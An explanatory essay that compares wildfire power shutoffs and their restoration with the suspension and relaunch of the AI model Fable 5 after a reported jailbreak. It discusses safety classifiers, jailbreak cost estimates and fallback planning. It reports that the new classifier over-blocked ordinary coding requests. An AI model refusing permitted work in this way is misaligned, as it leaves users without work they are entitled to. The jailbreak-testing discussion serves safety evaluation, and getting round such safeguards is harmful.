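### How the power comes back

A utility can't switch a line back on as soon as the wind drops, because a branch may have fallen across it while it was off. Restoring the current could then start the kind of fire the shutoff was meant to prevent.

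According to PG&E's report on a small shutoff in Kern County, the company began cutting power to 583 customers at 1:14 p.m. on 20 January 2025. Its meteorologists give each local zone a separate all-clear once the weather there no longer meets the minimum conditions for a shutoff, which include sustained winds above 19 mph and humidity below 30%. Two zones got the all-clear at 10:49 the next morning and two more at 12:20 p.m. About 12 people and two helicopters then checked 51 miles of line. They found no damage, and PG&E switched on each line once crews had checked it. Customers waited roughly 22 hours for the wind to drop, and restoration then took 1.9 hours on average.

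A large shutoff requires far more inspection. YubaNet, a Northern California news site, reported that after one shutoff affecting about 355,000 customers in 34 counties, PG&E had to check more than 17,000 miles of line, using nearly 1,800 ground patrols, 65 helicopters and a plane. If a storm causes damage, crews must make repairs as well as inspect the lines. In Colorado in December 2025, Xcel had at least 200 crews working and restoration was still slow, according to the City of Boulder. Residents complained of messages saying their power was back when it wasn't, or was hours away when it was already on.

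Some places can wait much longer than others for power to return in the same shutoff. On 15 October 2026, Gary (2026) reported in *PG&E safety power shutoff enters day 2* that some Bay Area customers might get power back sooner than expected. That evening, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Power shutoffs impacting thousands of customers across Shasta County* that shutoffs would probably continue until Saturday morning.

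The California commission proposed a time limit for restoring power in early 2020, the same day its president called PG&E's 2019 performance "unacceptable", according to Utility Dive. Under the rules listed by CPUC (2022), a utility must restore power within 24 hours of the end of the event, unless that would be unsafe, and its report must explain any circuit that took longer. PG&E counts the 24 hours from the all-clear, so the rule doesn't limit the total time customers go without power. If dangerous weather lasts four days, customers can lose power for five days without the utility breaking the rule.

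### The terms of Fable 5's return

Unlike a windstorm, a jailbreak doesn't pass on its own. The repair is also harder to check, because testers can't try every prompt the way a crew can inspect every mile of a power line.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited much longer for Mythos 5 than the American organisations approved in June. Even in September, only American organisations could use the next version, Mythos 5.1.

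Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff to help test them, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. These promises may have helped settle the dispute, but they did not make Fable 5 safer on the day it returned.

The new classifier made Fable 5 less useful. Anthropic had warned that it would flag more harmless coding requests, and *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes complaints on Reddit and similar sites that filters were blocking ordinary software work. These complaints don't show how common the problem was, but Anthropic lists debugging and secure coding among the harmless uses it doesn't intend to block. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that customers of one company that routes requests to different models wanted to rely less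 on Claude, partly because of the blocks.

Some customers still couldn't use Fable 5 after Anthropic restored it. McCann (2026) warned in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that standard enterprise accounts included no Fable 5 use, so the model wouldn't work for companies that hadn't set up paid credits.

Two months later Anthropic loosened the restrictions. *Made with Fable 5.1* said programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of the reduction came from allowing Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though it still can't write code to exploit them. Anthropic was therefore openly allowing the kind of work Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked, except for writing the exploit. That fits the company's claim that the finding was minor, but it was Anthropic's own decision, so it doesn't settle whether officials were right to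 worry about the exploit.

### What evidence should be enough

A block rate of 99% is weaker evidence than it sounds. Anthropic published the rate without the number of attempts, and testers would need to see about 300 attempts blocked in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 99%. Even 3,000 attempts with the same technique would provide little evidence about the block rate for a different one.

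A better test lets outsiders try any attack and measures how much effort they need to succeed. FAR.AI, a research organisation, ran such a test on four companies' models in July 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

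This is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards were strong compared with those of other models. But a foreign intelligence service, the attacker the government said it feared, could easily spend $14,000. FAR.AI was also looking for a way to unlock a wide range of help, whereas Amazon's technique was narrow.

No test will show that a model is perfectly safe, so the standard for restoring service has to be lower. In the invented example used throughout, with $200 billion at stake, each day of suspension costs users $60 million and avoids $120 million of expected harm. Suppose a quick fix on the third day removes 90% of the risk. Another day offline would then avoid only $12 million of expected harm and still cost $60 million. The provider should restore the service and keep improving the fix while people use it. In this example, any fix that removes more than half the risk is good enough.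 That share is hard to estimate, and a block rate for one technique doesn't measure it.

Whoever judges the evidence may have a stake in the outcome. The provider wants its revenue back, and officials who ordered a suspension may not want to admit a false alarm. The public knows the verdict of CAISI, the government's testing centre, mainly through Anthropic, and retellings have made it sound more exact than it was in Anthropic's account. For example, McCann wrote that CAISI had confirmed the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't attribute that figure to CAISI.

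Publishing CAISI's results without the details an attacker could use would help, as would letting more outsiders test. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* praises Anthropic's new reporting programme because researchers can join without signing a secrecy agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing, and tell other companies about the same flaw. But the programme doesn't pay researchers and covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

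### Whether a suspension should lapse

A suspension that lasts until somebody proves the model safe may never end, because nobody can prove that. If the suspension has an expiry date instead, whoever wants to keep the model off has to show why. California's 24-hour limit works similarly. Once the weather clears, power returns by default, and the utility has to explain any exception.

A suspension could expire before the flaw is fixed. Attackers could wait for the deadline, and a provider might stall until it passed. Renewal therefore has to be easy while the danger remains. On the last day, testers could repeat the reported attack on the repaired model. If the attack still works and gives an attacker something that other models don't, the suspension continues for another fixed period. If it fails, or produces only what anyone can get elsewhere, the service returns, perhaps with a stricter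 filter for a while.

Expiry matters most for government orders, since a provider that is losing revenue hardly needs a reminder to end its own suspension.

### Whom backup power reaches

People need an alternative while an AI service is suspended. During a power shutoff, California requires utilities to open community resource centres with water, toilets, phone service and chargers that can run medical devices. The centres are normally open from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m., so they don't help someone who needs a breathing machine overnight, but utilities must tell customers where to find electricity after closing time.

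The Kern County shutoff gives a rough idea of how people use this help. PG&E opened one centre, and 228 people came, a large number for an outage of 583 accounts. But 211 took a bag of supplies and left, and only 17 stayed. People seem to have used the centre mainly to collect snacks, blankets and phone chargers.

Home batteries do more for people with medical equipment. Since July 2020, PG&E has given away about 26,000 to medical baseline customers in areas of high fire danger. In Kern County, 26 medical baseline customers lost power, and 15 customers in the area had a battery from this programme. The programme therefore probably reached more than half of the registered households, which is fairly good, but it doesn't reach people who need electricity for their health and never registered.

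Other help varied by county. PG&E works with food banks, meal delivery services and accessible transport providers in some counties, but had no such partners in Kern. Customers there could call a helpline for referrals, which assisted 43 of them.

This shutoff was short and small, which made it a much easier test than the Los Angeles shutoffs that month. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, the power there stayed off so long that even communities that had bought backup supplies after earlier shutoffs used them up. A fallback has to last as long as the suspension, and an AI provider may not know how long that will be.

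### Sorting AI dependencies

An organisation needs to know which AI systems it uses before it can prepare fallbacks for them. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes that financial firms list every AI system behind their important services, including those inside software they bought. For each system, they would then ask how badly the service would suffer without it and what could replace it. Shelby calls a dependency *substitutable* if another model could take over in reasonable time, *degradable* if the firm could fall back on a slower or simpler method, and *irreducible* if there is no workable alternative.

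| Tier | Importance to the service | Fallback | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | None | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler method | Practise using it |
| 3 | Low | None | Watch that the system doesn't become more important |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Routine checks |

Shelby's best example is transaction monitoring, in which a firm such as a bank checks payments for signs of crime. The firm used to do this with a rules engine, a program that follows fixed instructions, such as flagging transfers above a certain amount, but then replaced it with a machine-learning model. The model belongs in tier 2 if the firm kept the old engine in working order, and in tier 1 if the firm removed it and has no other method. In the tier 1 case, if the model stopped, the firm would have to let payments through unchecked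 or hold them all up.

To keep the engine as a fallback, the bank would have to keep updating its rules as well as storing them, because rules written three years ago won't catch newer kinds of fraud. Removing the engine looks like a sensible saving, since it does nothing on a normal day. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" when it exists on paper but has no staff, or when nobody remembers how to run it.

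Shelby offers no data on how many firms are in tier 1 or whether the classification leads firms to prepare better. The classification could also give false comfort, because a firm that writes "use another provider" beside ten systems may find that all ten rely on the same one. Shelby therefore recommends adding up everything that depends on each provider, since several unimportant uses can together make a critical dependency.

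### Four fallbacks and how they fail

| Fallback | Main advantage | If everyone switches at once | If nobody has practised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same provider | Needs few changes | Slows down until the provider gives it more chips | Instructions written for the newer model may not work |
| Another provider's model | Survives the loss of the whole first provider | Runs out of capacity | Contracts, privacy approvals or software connections may be missing |
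| Open-weight model | Nobody can switch it off centrally | Rented chips run short | Few staff know how to run it |
| Human work | Needs no model | Firms compete for the same temporary staff | Staff are slow, make mistakes or have left |

An older model was the natural fallback in June 2026 because Opus 4.8 stayed online. The chips that ran the suspended model are also free to run its predecessor, which helps in a rush. But an older model is no use if the flaw affects the whole model family or an order covers everything the provider makes.

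Shelby doesn't consider what happens when every firm carries out its plan on the same day. Suppose one provider handles half of all requests and two others handle a quarter each, with every provider using 70% of its capacity. If the largest one stops, the other two can take on only about 43% of its requests. More than half of the displaced requests would go unanswered, even if every customer's plan to switch had worked in a test. A hospital could avoid this by paying to reserve capacity in advance, but other customers would then be turned away.

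Hugging Face could turn to an open-weight model in July because it had its own machines and skilled staff. A firm that has to rent chips at short notice may find none available. Attackers can use open-weight models too, so a provider that sends its customers to one can hardly treat it as a safer substitute for its own model.

Shelby argues that human skills fade when AI does the work, but gives no measurements. In customer support, by contrast, staff who had used an AI assistant for months stayed fast when it failed. Those workers had been answering customers every day with suggestions from the AI, so the finding may not apply to people who have stopped doing a task altogether or to new staff who never learned it. One way to maintain skills is to have people handle a small share of cases without AI all year.

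Practice also shows whether a plan works. California's utilities must run a shutoff exercise every year by 1 July, using the same chain of decisions as in a real shutoff. A firm could copy this by turning off its main model for an afternoon. Firms that share a provider would learn more by doing this on the same afternoon.

### Whether providers owe their users a fallback

One argument for such a duty is that providers invite people to rely on their models and keep the power to withdraw them. A provider can also prepare more cheaply than its customers can, because one older model kept ready could serve thousands of businesses that would otherwise each have to build a substitute. Anthropic already does something similar on a small scale when it passes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8.

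Electric utilities don't owe every customer backup power, even though their customers can't switch to another network. PG&E generally doesn't provide generators to individual facilities, but it makes exceptions when a long outage would endanger the public, and gives priority to hospitals with intensive care. In Kern County, 33 critical facilities lost power, and PG&E supplied a generator to one that had no backup plan of its own.

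AI customers usually have more choice than that, and they know things the provider can't. For example, only the bank knows that it has removed its rules engine. Partly for this reason, British financial rules require each firm to decide how much disruption each important service can tolerate and to show that it can stay within that limit. If the provider guaranteed a fallback, some firms would stop keeping their own and would have nothing to use if the provider's older models also went offline.

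So requiring providers to keep a substitute running for every user would be too demanding and may leave businesses less prepared. A narrower duty is easier to defend. A provider that sells a model for work where a stoppage could injure people should keep a tested substitute running and tell those customers which one it is. The customers should also have a backup that doesn't depend on the provider. Patients and others who have no contract with the provider should be able to rely on the hospital or company that serves them.

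Individuals who depend directly on a provider's app have no such organisation to support them, so they have a stronger claim to the provider's help. A provider could let them register, as medical baseline customers do, and help them move to an alternative. This would miss people who never sign up, just as PG&E's batteries don't reach customers who never sign up for them.

When no weaker model is good enough for the task, the provider might keep a few approved customers connected to the suspended model, as the government allowed with Mythos 5. If that would be too dangerous, the provider has no fallback to offer and should tell the hospital this before the hospital signs a contract.
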